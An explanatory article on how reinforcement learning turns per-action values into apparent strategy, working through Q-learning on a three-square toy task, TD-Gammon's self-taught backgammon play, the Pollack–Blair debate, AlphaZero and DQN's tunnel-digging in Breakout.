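# How reinforcement learning turns the value of single actions into strategy

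## How a learning program gives each action a value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a score for the result. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely and the others less likely. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play board games and video games, to control robots and, in recent years, to improve the answers of language models.

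In *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto trace the method to two lines of research that were largely separate for decades. One began with experiments on animals. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in his "Law of Effect" that animals become more likely to repeat responses followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat those followed by discomfort. The other came from engineering. In the 1950s Richard Bellman and others worked out how to compute the best way to control a system whose behaviour they could already fully describe. Chris Watkins combined the two in 1989 with a method that reaches the same kind of solution by trial and error alone.

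A reinforcement learning program chooses one small action at a time, such as a step, a joystick move or the next word of a text. Over hundreds of these choices, it may give up a gain now for a larger one later, and people watching will call that a strategy. Whether they are right depends on what the program learned in training. In the simplest case, it learned a table of numbers with one entry for every action in every situation.

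### Three squares, a key and a door

In a simple example, a program moves between three squares in a row. It starts on the middle square, with a key on the left square and a door on the right one. The program picks up the key by stepping onto the left square, and its only possible step from there is back to the middle. Reaching the door ends the attempt, usually called an episode, and gives a reward of 1 if the program has the key and 0.3 if it doesn't. No other step gives a reward.

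The state is the situation as the program receives it at one step. Here it is the program's square and whether it holds the key, so "middle with key" and "middle without key" are different states. An action is the smallest choice the program makes, which in this world is a step left or right. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The reward is the number the training process gives the program after an action.

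What the program can learn depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state didn't record whether the program had the key, the program would receive the same input on the middle square before and after fetching it. A fixed rule for that square could then send the program left every time, and it would go back and forth forever, or right every time, and it would collect only 0.3. To collect the 1, the program would need a policy that chose partly at random.

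The reward defines the task. Sutton and Barto adopt the hypothesis that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In practice, they say, the reward should convey what the designer wants and leave open how to achieve it. If a designer rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture them and lose the game. Adding rewards of this kind is called reward shaping (one form, potential-based shaping, does not change which policy is best). In the three squares, therefore, the key itself earns no reward.

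What the program has to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. A reward of 1 that arrives on the hundredth step adds 0.37 to the return at γ = 0.99 and about 0.00003 at γ = 0.9, so γ largely determines how far ahead an action's consequences can matter. Discounting can also keep the return finite in a task that never ends, where the plain sum of rewards may be infinite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

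### Values and the Bellman equation

The program must choose an action before it knows the return, so it uses a value function, which is a learned estimate of the expected return. The estimate can be for a state, written v(s), or for an action in a state, written Q(s, a).

A square's reward and its value can differ, as a small grid in Sutton and Barto's book illustrates. A program wanders at random over 25 squares, with γ at 0.9, and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move out of square A earns a reward of 10 and puts the program at the bottom of the grid, where it is likely to bump into the edge. Any move out of square B earns 5 and puts it nearer the middle. Under random wandering, A has a value of 8.8, less than its reward, and B has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward. Under the best possible policy, the values rise to 24.4 and 19.4 because the program heads back to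 A each time.

Values of neighbouring states have to fit together, and the Bellman equation states how:

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γ v(s′))

The first sum runs over the actions a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in state s. The second runs over the possible next states and rewards, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′ and reward r. The value of a state is therefore the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted expected value of the state that follows. In the grid, A leads to a square worth −1.3, and 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) is about 8.8, which matches the value of A.

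For the best policy the equation takes a slightly different form, with a maximum in place of the average over actions:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. A program whose values satisfy this equation no longer needs to look ahead. As Sutton and Barto point out, it can act in the way that is best in the long run by choosing the action with the largest value in the present state, because each value already reflects everything that may follow.

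### Learning from the next estimate

An engineer who knows all the probabilities p can solve these equations directly, one for each unknown value. A learning program usually does not have the probabilities. It does have its own experience, one step at a time, and after each step it can compare its old estimate with a slightly better informed one. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error:

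δ = r + γ v(s′) − v(s)

Sutton and Barto explain temporal-difference learning with the example of a drive home. A driver leaves the office and expects to be home in 30 minutes. Five minutes later she reaches her car, sees that it is raining, and now expects another 35 minutes, 40 in all. She moves her first estimate from 30 towards 40 at the car, without waiting until she is home, and does the same at each later stage of the journey.

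*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* describes this as learning "a guess from a guess". Mathematicians have proved that, for a fixed policy and a table of values, the estimates converge to the true values if the corrections shrink in a suitable way. Nobody has proved that the method learns faster than waiting for the final outcome, though in practice it usually does on tasks with an element of chance.

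Watkins's method of 1989, Q-learning, applies the same correction to the values of actions:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

In state s, the program takes an action a, usually the one with the highest entry but occasionally a random one, so that it also tries alternatives. It receives reward r and moves to state s′. It looks up the highest entry for s′, discounts it and adds r. Then it moves the entry for a in s a fraction α, the step size, of the way towards the result. The entries converge to the values of the best policy, even if the program continues to make random moves, provided that it keeps returning to every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably.

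Suppose every entry in the three-square example starts at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1, so that each update replaces the old entry. On the first pass along the key route, the entries for the first two steps stay at 0, because those steps give no reward and lead to states whose entries are still 0. The last step reaches the door with the key, and its entry becomes 1. On the second pass, the step from the left square back to the middle leads to a state with an entry of 1, so its entry becomes 0.9. On the third pass, the entry for "left" at the start becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

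| | Start, no key: left | Left square, with key: right | Middle, with key: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After pass 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After that, the temporal-difference errors on the route are all zero and these entries stop changing. The entry for "right" at the start is 0.3 once the program has tried it. The entry for "left" is now 0.81, so a program that does nothing but pick the action with the larger entry will walk away from the door, fetch the key and come back.

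During the first two passes, the door has the higher value, 0.3 against 0 for "left". A program that tried the door first and from then on always took the highest entry would never go left, so learning the longer route depends on a few random moves early in training. Smaller step sizes slow learning further. With α = 0.5, "left" passes 0.3 only on the fifth run along the route. But smaller step sizes average over luck, whereas a step size of 1 lets each chance result overwrite the one before.

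With γ = 0.5, the same three passes give values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The key route is now worth less than the adjacent reward of 0.3, so the program takes that reward instead. Its choice switches at a discount factor of about 0.55, where γ² equals 0.3, even though the squares, the key and the rewards stay the same.

Value moves back from the reward by one step each time the program travels the route. If the reward is three hundred steps away, a program that learns only this way must travel the same route three hundred times before the value recorded for the first action changes. Multi-step methods need fewer passes because they use several successive rewards at once to correct an estimate.

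### From tables to networks

The table for the three squares has five entries, and one for tic-tac-toe is still easy to store. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and no program will ever visit more than a small fraction of them. For problems of that size, a neural network replaces the table. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes a description of the state and outputs values. Instead of overwriting one entry, an update shifts the weights so that the output for this state moves towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Because all states share the same weights, the shift also changes the values of states the program has never met. This lets the program play sensibly in new positions if similar positions should have similar values, but otherwise correcting one value makes others less accurate. Most of the convergence proofs cover only tables. A network also has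 no list of entries to read, so researchers need experiments to find out what it has learned.

Other methods adjust the policy itself. In policy-gradient learning, the network outputs a probability for each action, and training shifts the weights so that actions that turn out better than usual become more probable. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − v(s), measures how much better an action is than the average expected in that state. Suppose that an agent at the start of the three squares, with γ = 0.9, goes left or right with equal probability and walks straight to the door after picking up the key. Going left is worth 0.81 and going right 0.3, so the average is 0.555, and the advantage is 0.255 for "left" and −0.255 for "right". The update follows the average of A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s), as Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep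 Reinforcement Learning*. The second factor is the direction of change in the weights that makes action a more probable, so a positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. Without the subtraction, every try of "right" would also raise its probability, because going right brings some reward too. The average has to be estimated, often by a second network. Group-relative methods, which are common for language models, estimate it from the grades of several answers to the same question.

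### The credit assignment problem

Learning programs that use tables, networks or policy gradients all face what Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, named the credit assignment problem. A game of chess involves a vast number of decisions but ends in a single win or loss, and the program must divide the credit for that result among them.

The simplest method is to give every move in a game equal credit for the result. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a tic-tac-toe learner out of matchboxes, one for each position, with a different colour of bead for each possible move. He chose each move by drawing a bead at random, and after the game he added beads to the boxes he had used, or took some away, depending on the result. A blunder in a won game earns the same reward as the winning move, and the difference between them shows up only in the average over many games, which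 is good enough for tic-tac-toe.

Minsky doubted that it would carry over to hard problems. He argued that if a million decisions contribute to a success, giving each a millionth of the credit works only where the decisions are largely independent. His example was a system by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write computer programs of 64 instructions. Whenever a program worked, the system made each of its instructions more likely to appear again in the same place. On simple problems it took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. The system credited each instruction separately, although an instruction is useful only in combination with others.

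Minsky's own remedy was to divide a problem into subgoals, reward success at each, and give the machine increasingly difficult exercises. He also described an early form of the other remedy, used in Arthur Samuel's checkers program. The program compared its direct evaluation of a position with the evaluation it got after searching several moves ahead, and used the difference to learn from each move before the game was over. The temporal-difference error makes a similar comparison, but uses the state that actually comes next instead of a search.

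It is unsettled how well an action's value measures its credit for the outcome. In their survey, Pignatelli and colleagues describe a case in which the first choice decides the whole outcome. After a good first choice, every later action has the full value of 1, though none of them contributes anything. The advantage is a better measure here because it is zero for all of these later actions. The survey's authors find broad agreement on the informal idea of credit but none on its mathematical definition. They also describe a trade-off between action values and measures of what an action causes. Action values are comparatively easy to learn, but they record a statistical association between actions and outcomes and can fail when the environment changes. Causal measures would hold up better but are much harder to learn from experience.

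### Strategy and planning

A strategy is a pattern of actions over many steps that gives up something now for a gain later and that can be described by its aim. By this definition, the program with γ = 0.9 has a strategy. It gives up 0.3 to get 1, and "fetch the key first" describes what it does. But that description is the observer's. The table has a 0.81 next to a 0.3, and none of its five entries represents a purpose or an order of actions. The 0.81 is there only because the key leads to the larger reward, which is why the description predicts the behaviour so well. Training, however, stored only the value of that result, so any action that leads to a reward of 1 two steps later would have the same entry.

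Sutton and Barto compare two learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, on a grid where the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100, and about one move in ten is random. Q-learning learns the values of the route along the edge, and the random moves occasionally send the program over. Sarsa learns a longer route that keeps away from the cliff. The rules differ in one term of the update. Q-learning uses the highest value for the next state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the program takes there, even if that action is random. Observers can read character as well as purpose into the effects of this one term, and might call the Q-learning program reckless and the Sarsa program careful.

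Planning is narrower than strategy. It means choosing an action by forming possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their consequences, which requires a model that predicts what the program's actions do. Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it learns values from experience without being given a model or explicitly building one. Sutton and Barto describe a simple tic-tac-toe learner that sets traps several moves deep for a short-sighted opponent, though it has no model of the opponent and never searches through sequences of moves. It does use the rules to determine which position each of its own next moves would produce. The rest of its apparent foresight comes from the values of those positions.

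A program with good values and a program that plans may behave identically in familiar conditions, but they can behave differently when conditions change. Suppose the door begins to give a reward of 0.9 without the key. A planner whose model includes the new reward compares 0.9 with the 0.81 for fetching the key first, and immediately goes right. A frozen policy, which is a trained policy with learning switched off, keeps fetching the key because its choice still depends on the old value of 0.3 for going right. If learning stays on, the program will correct that value in its table, but only after a random move takes it straight to the door.

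For any trained system, it helps to ask separately what the training rewarded, what the program learned, and whose goal the result serves. In the three squares, the training rewarded the program for reaching the door, with more for bringing the key and less for taking longer, and the program learned five numbers. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish an objective goal, where a designer holds the preferences and a separate program does the maximising, from a subjective one, where the program itself holds the preferences. The goal here is objective, and the designer expressed it as much through the discount factor as through the rewards. If a designer wanted the program to fetch the key but set γ at 0.5, the program would go straight to the door, even though the learning had worked correctly.

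## Backgammon, where the only reward is the final result

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained a neural network to play backgammon by letting it play both sides of hundreds of thousands of games. He called the program TD-Gammon, after temporal-difference learning. Its only reward was a score at the end of each game. Within a few years it played about as well as the best human players.

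In backgammon, two players race 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, rolling dice to determine how far they can move. The first to take every checker off the board wins. A checker alone on a point is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point keep the opponent from landing there, so several such points in a row can trap the opponent's checkers behind them. A player who finishes before the opponent has taken off any checkers wins a gammon, which counts double. Players often have to decide whether to leave a blot, and risk losing ground, for the chance of a stronger position a few turns later.

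Looking far ahead in backgammon is impractical because there are 21 different rolls of two dice and about 20 legal ways to play each, so every turn multiplies the possibilities by about 400. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) gives a figure of 30 to 40 for chess. Backgammon programs therefore depended on judging positions well, and programmers took that judgement from experts. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games and used features he had designed by hand. It won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

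### One move

The first TD-Gammon network had 198 inputs, 40 hidden units and four outputs. Hidden units are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between its inputs and its outputs. The inputs describe the board, mostly by giving the number of checkers of each colour on each point. The outputs estimate the probabilities of the four possible results, which are a plain win or a gammon for White or for Black. From these the program calculates White's expected payoff:

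payoff = P(White wins) + 2 P(White gammon) − P(Black wins) − 2 P(Black gammon)

On each turn, the program lists the legal plays for the roll and uses the rules to work out the position each one leads to. The network estimates the payoff of each position, and the program makes the play with the highest payoff for the side whose turn it is. It then rolls for the other side and chooses a play in the same way, using the same network. It never stores a plan for a later turn.

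Training corrects the network after each move. Suppose the network gave White a 55% chance of winning in the previous position and gives 60% in the new one. There is no reward yet and the discount factor is 1, so the temporal-difference error is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, and training adjusts the weights to raise the estimate for the earlier position slightly. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so if White has won, the last estimate moves towards 1. Only this final correction uses information about who won, and over many games the other corrections carry that information back to earlier positions.

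### Correcting older estimates as well

A program that corrects only its latest estimate learns slowly when the reward is far away. Richard Sutton's TD(λ), which Tesauro used, also corrects the estimates from earlier in the same game. It does so with an eligibility trace, a list that holds one number for each weight in the network:

eₜ = γλ eₜ₋₁ + ∇v(sₜ)

w ← w + α δₜ eₜ

In the first line, ∇v(sₜ) measures how much a small change in each weight would change the current estimate. The program adds this to the old trace, after shrinking the old trace by the factor γλ. The trace is therefore a fading record of how much each weight influenced recent estimates. The second line changes every weight in proportion to its trace and to δₜ, the temporal-difference error at step t. With γ = 1 and no reward before the end of the game, as in TD-Gammon, the two lines amount to a single formula:

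change in w = α (v(sₜ₊₁) − v(sₜ)) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇v(sₖ)

The sum runs over all the positions so far, from k = 1 to t. Only the latest estimate changes when λ = 0, while at λ = 1 every earlier estimate also changes by the full error, which amounts to training each position on the final result. Tesauro chose 0.7, so the estimate one move earlier gets 70% of the correction, the one before that 49%, and the one ten moves earlier about 3%.

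In the example of the key and the door, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1, the first pass along the key route left the three entries at 0, 0 and 1. With traces and λ = 0.7, it would leave them at about 0.40, 0.63 and 1. The entry for going left would then already be higher than the 0.3 for going straight to the door.

In backgammon, the traces mattered little. Smaller values of λ gave about the same strength of play, and after 1992 Tesauro set λ to 0, which halved the computation.

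### What the first network learned

The network's weights started out random, so its play was random too. Games between experienced people last 50 to 60 moves, but these lasted hundreds or even thousands, until one side got all its checkers off the board more or less by accident. Tesauro (1992) wrote in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that he had not expected this set-up to produce anything useful. He meant it as a reference point for more sensible approaches.

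Within a few thousand games, however, the network was hitting the opponent's blots, avoiding blots of its own, and occupying new points. At this stage it gave each feature of the board a fixed value. Later the value depended on the rest of the position. Holding the 7 point, for instance, is useful early in the game, when it blocks the opponent and gives other checkers a place to land, but it is a liability once the other checkers are home. After 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation, Tesauro tested the network against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. A random network won about 1% of games and Tesauro's trained network won 66.2%. An identically built network trained on more than 15,000 positions labelled with an expert's choices won at most 59.4%. The self-taught network also won half of 10,000 games against Neurogammon, which used expert knowledge.

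The network played the opening and middle game well but the final race poorly. The theory of credit assignment would suggest the opposite, because moves near the end are closest to the reward and their values should be the easiest to learn. These tests hid the weakness because Gammontool's own routine played the race for both sides. Tesauro concluded that the way the network represented the board mattered more than the distance from the reward.

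The network played well even though its estimates were typically off by about 10%, and the best play is often better than the alternatives by 1% or less. To choose a move, the program only needs to put the positions in the right order. It can do this because the positions available on one turn are nearly alike, so its errors on them are similar. Tesauro gives an example with two moves whose true chances of winning are 84.6% and 84.0%. Estimates of 71.9% and 62.1% would lead the program to the right move, even though they are much less accurate than estimates of 84.2% and 84.3%, which would lead it to the wrong one.

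### From self-taught beginner to world class

For version 1.0 Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the inputs and kept the self-play. Later versions had more training and a limited search. The table combines his figures with those in *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter from a draft of Sutton and Barto's textbook.

| Version | Hidden units | Hand-made features | Training games | Search | Result |
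|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (1991) | 40 | No | 200,000 | 1 ply | Level with Neurogammon |
| 1.0 (1991) | 80 | Yes | 300,000 | 1 ply | −13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 40 | Yes | 800,000 | 2 ply | −7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 (1993) | 80 | Yes | 1,500,000 | 2 ply | −1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 (1995) | 80 | Yes | 1,500,000 | 3 ply | +6 points in 20 games |
| 3.1 (1998) | 160 | Yes | Over 6,000,000 | 3 ply | −8 points in 100 games |

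Accounts differ on some of these numbers. Sutton and Barto report 300,000 games for version 0.0. They list 160 hidden units for version 3.0 in their text but 80 in their table. Other accounts list 80 hidden units for version 2.0.

A ply is one player's turn. In a one-ply search, the program scores only the positions it can reach immediately. In a two-ply search, it takes its four or five most promising plays, goes through the opponent's possible rolls, assumes the opponent makes the reply with the best immediate score, and averages the results. This is planning, but it looks only one reply ahead. Training stayed the same, so the two-ply search used values that the network had learned without it.

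The human opponents were among the best in the world, but a few dozen games are weak evidence of skill because dice affect the results so much. Version 3.1 lost the 1998 match by only 8 points, and it lost 32 points on a single bad double, which is an offer to double the stakes during a game. Doubling was never part of the training. Tesauro added a formula afterwards that used the network's estimates to decide when to double.

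Better evidence comes from rollouts, in which a program plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Sutton and Barto report that Tesauro's rollouts showed version 3.1 had a "lopsided advantage" over top players in moving checkers and a "slight edge" in doubling. Tesauro's *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) rates the network's judgement as equal to that of human experts without lookahead and better than that of the best experts with a shallow search, so most of the skill was already in the values.

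### The opening plays

For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, which is called slotting. This leaves a blot that the opponent will often hit, but if the blot survives, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to move one of its two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point, which is called splitting. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published a rollout by TD-Gammon in which splitting did better. A few top players won tournaments with it, and by 1995, Tesauro reports, slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments. Slotting later made a partial return for 2-1.

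In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He hit a blot and used the rest of the roll to make a blocking point, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon also chose the hit but moved both rear checkers to the 17 point. In a rollout, its play was better by nearly a tenth of a point per game, which is a large margin for one decision.

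TD-Gammon performed these rollouts, so they are not fully independent evidence. If the network misplayed certain kinds of positions, its rollouts would be wrong about those positions too. But the tournament results of people who switched to splitting came from games against human opponents. Kit Woolsey, one of the game's leading analysts, studied dozens of TD-Gammon's games and considered its positional judgement far better than his own, above all in choosing between bold and safe plays. He found it weaker in technical positions that depend on exact calculation.

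Hand-made features can't explain the preference for splitting. The 1992 network had none, and Tesauro had already noticed that it split its rear checkers rather than slot. The network trained on expert choices preferred slower, blocking play, as the expert did, and often reached complicated positions that it could not evaluate well. The self-taught network had at least learned to handle the positions its own style led to.

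### Was it the learning method or the game?

Pollack and Blair argued in *Why Did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996) that Tesauro's learning method contributed less to TD-Gammon's success than the nature of backgammon itself. Their evidence, given in full in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), was a network of similar design that learned without temporal-difference errors.

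Pollack and Blair started with a "champion" network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, then made a copy and added a little random noise to the copy's weights. The two networks played a few games in pairs, with the same dice rolls for both games in a pair. If the copy won at least three out of four, Pollack and Blair moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. As the champion improved, they required more wins. This very simple method, called hill-climbing, doesn't estimate anyone's chance of winning or assign credit to single moves. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program that Tesauro had trained on expert choices. Their best network reached 45%, which they believed was about the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks.

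If such a crude method works, something about the task must make learning easy. In backgammon, the dice force a program that plays itself into new positions, whereas in chess it may repeat the same few kinds of game and never learn to deal with others. Backgammon also has no draws for the two sides to settle into, and even random play eventually ends in a win. Pollack and Blair measured the chance of winning during games and found that it usually stays between about 15% and 85% while the two sides can still hit each other, so almost every move can affect the result. Self-play helps too, because the opponent is always at the learner's own level. When Pollack and Blair trained networks against a fixed opponent instead, learning was slow if that opponent was too strong and levelled off if it was too weak.

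In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, Tesauro (1998) was surprised that Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing worked at all, but disputed that its results were similar to his own. He ran his 1992 networks against Pubeval. The one with 20 hidden units, the same number as Pollack and Blair's, won nearly 56% of its games, and the one with 40 won 60%. Pollack and Blair's network won 40–45%. Tesauro estimated that the difference between this and 56% was worth 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

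Pubeval gives each feature of the board a fixed value, regardless of the other features. A network that learns how features combine should be able to beat it, but networks trained by hill-climbing never did. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his network won 41% of its games against Pubeval, and its weights stayed so small that the hidden units did little more than add up the inputs. On Tesauro's account, hill-climbing learned that blots are bad and points are good, but stopped before it learned when a point becomes a liability.

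Later work weakens one part of this reply. *GP-Gammon* (2005) describes programs that learned by simulated evolution, the best of which won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval, so temporal-difference learning is not the only way to pass that benchmark. Still, Pollack and Blair's experiment shows only that backgammon is unusually forgiving, and they said that hill-climbing is not as good as reinforcement learning in general. Tesauro had made much the same point about dice in 1995, and expected that programs for chess or Go would need some other source of variety. The dice and the self-play explain why learning could start from nothing, but not why there was a gap of 15 percentage points between two networks that had the same dice, the same kind of self-play and nearly the same design.

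### Chess and Go, with search and without

Games without dice needed additional techniques. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from self-play, again rewarded only for the result. Its network outputs a value for the position and a probability for each move, and a search uses both to explore promising sequences of moves. Unlike TD-Gammon, AlphaZero searched during training as well. The network learned to predict the moves that the search ranked highest, which improved the next search. Random noise in the choice of moves added some of the variety that dice provide in backgammon.

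In its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, search contributed much of the playing strength. DeepMind rated the full program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 10 to 1. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. That was close to the rating of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten a professional using search, but the network would have had almost no chance against the full program.

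In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a program can play chess without search. They took 10 million human games, had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and trained a network with 270 million weights to reproduce the estimates. The network played the move with the highest value, as TD-Gammon 1.0 did. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only about 2,300 against other programs. Stockfish used search to make its estimates, so much of the lookahead was done before the network played any games.

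The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When every good move has a value close to 100%, the values don't show which one makes progress, so the researchers let Stockfish take over in such positions. This problem isn't visible in backgammon because checkers move backwards only when hit, so even aimless play eventually finishes the game.

Search has continued to help since then. In work presented in 2025, another Google DeepMind team trained a language model to evaluate chess positions and found that it played better with search than without. The strongest chess engines, including Stockfish, still use search.

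TD-Gammon 1.0 shows how much a program can do without planning if its value estimates are good enough. To choose between a bold play and a safe one, it looks one step ahead and compares the estimated values of the resulting positions, which already account for the risk of being hit next turn and the chance of winning forty turns later. Its choice also depends on the payoffs used in training. In the last game of a match, for example, a gammon may be worth no more than a plain win. Because the network estimates the four results separately, a programmer can remove the gammon bonus from the payoff formula without retraining, but the probabilities would still come from games in which both sides were playing for gammons.

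## Breakout, where a reaction to the screen looks like a plan

After TD-Gammon, researchers tried similar methods on chess, Go and checkers with less success, and many concluded that the approach worked only in backgammon. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind revived the approach in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), with a program that learned to play video games from the picture on the screen. They called the program a deep Q-network, or DQN.

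Breakout was one of the seven games DQN was tested on. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play, and the ball knocks bricks out of a wall above. The player scores points for each brick and loses one of five lives for each missed ball. DQN averaged 168 points, compared with 31 for an expert human player after about two hours of practice and 1.2 for random moves. In 2015 DeepMind published an improved version that averaged about 400 in Breakout and played 49 games about as well as a professional games tester.

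The 2015 program became famous for clearing a narrow column of bricks at the side of the wall and sending the ball through the gap. The ball then bounced around behind the wall, knocking out brick after brick without the program having to hit it again. People who play Breakout use the same trick on purpose.

### From pixels to joystick moves

Tesauro gave TD-Gammon's network the number of checkers on each point. DQN received only the image, with no indication of which pixels were the ball, the paddle or the bricks. The program turned each frame grey, shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels and combined it with the previous three. The state consisted of these four images because a single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

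The network used the four images to calculate a value for each joystick action. In Breakout, the actions are moving left, moving right, launching the ball and doing nothing. The program usually took the action with the highest value. It repeated each action for four frames, so it made about 15 decisions a second. All its actions were random at first, but the share fell to one in ten over the first million frames.

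The reward was based on the change in the score. Scores differ greatly between games, so during training DeepMind replaced every gain with 1 and every loss with −1. Bricks in the higher rows of Breakout earn more points, but every brick gave the same reward in training.

The network carried nothing over from one decision to the next. Its only record of the past was the four images, which covered about a fifth of a second.

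### Experience replay and the target network

DQN used Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Earlier researchers had shown that this combination could be unstable, with values that grew without limit. DeepMind used two techniques to prevent this.

The first, experience replay, dates from work by Long-Ji Lin in the early 1990s. The program stored each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and kept the most recent million steps. For each update, it drew 32 of these at random and corrected their values, instead of learning only from the step it had just taken.

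Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for using replay. The program can learn from the same step many times. Drawing steps at random also breaks up runs of nearly identical images, which would otherwise keep pushing the weights in the same direction. Finally, replay weakens a feedback loop between what the program does and what it learns. If moving left has the highest value, the paddle stays on the left, and without replay almost all the training data would come from that side. The network could then lose what it had learned about the right.

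*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) improved on the random draw by choosing steps with large temporal-difference errors more often. This version did better than the original on 41 of 49 games.

DeepMind added the second technique, the target network, in 2015. Without it, each update moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), but the same weights produce both numbers. If two successive screens each have a value of 10, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, then the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 and the error is 0.9. An update that raises the first value by 0.5 also raises the second by 0.5, because the screens look almost the same. The target then rises to about 11.4, so the error is still about 0.9.

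The 2015 version therefore calculated targets with an older copy of the network and replaced the copy only once every 10,000 updates. In the example, the target would stay at 10.9 and the error would fall to 0.4. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "slowing down the moving target".

DeepMind also trained versions without replay, the target network or both, in shorter runs. On Breakout the program scored 317 with both techniques, 241 without the target network, 10 without replay and 3 with neither. Replay made most of the difference, which helps explain why the 2013 program worked without a target network.

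### The tunnel and the plot of values

DeepMind's recordings show DQN after 100, 200, 400 and 600 games of training, and by 600 it was digging the tunnel. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* listed this among its "surprisingly far-sighted strategies".

DeepMind also plotted the network's estimate of the state's value during a game. While the program was clearing bricks from the bottom row, the estimate was about 17, with a small peak at each brick. It rose to about 21 when the ball was about to break through to the top of the wall, and to more than 23 once the ball was through. Part of the increase therefore came before the rewards it predicted.

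With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one. At 15 decisions a second, 69 steps take less than five seconds, and a ball behind the wall can hit many bricks in that time.

### How values can dig a tunnel

Early in training, the ball gets above the wall only by accident. Once there, it hits bricks in quick succession, so screens with the ball above the wall gain high values. The updates then raise the values of the screens just before these, where the ball is rising towards an open gap. Later updates raise the values of screens where the ball is falling and the paddle is in place to send it to the gap, and then of screens where the column still has a brick or two to clear before the gap opens.

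Suppose the ball is falling and the program can return it either to the middle of the wall or to an almost empty column at the side. Either shot breaks a brick on the twentieth step, for a reward of 1. Suppose also that the screen after the middle shot has a value of 17 and the screen after the side shot has a value of 21, as at the two stages in DeepMind's plot. The two shots are then worth:

middle: 0.99¹⁹ × 1 + 0.99²⁰ × 17 ≈ 14.7

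side: 0.99¹⁹ × 1 + 0.99²⁰ × 21 ≈ 18.0

The program makes the joystick moves that put the paddle in position for the side shot because those moves have the higher value. On the next return, it repeats the calculation with a new picture. It doesn't need to remember that it is digging, because the half-empty column is on the screen at every step. If someone put the missing bricks back mid-game, then within a few decisions the program would be acting as if the column had never been touched.

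This explanation shows that the program can dig a tunnel without a stored plan. The network might still work out a sequence of moves within the single calculation that turns images into values, but it doesn't need to do so to dig the tunnel.

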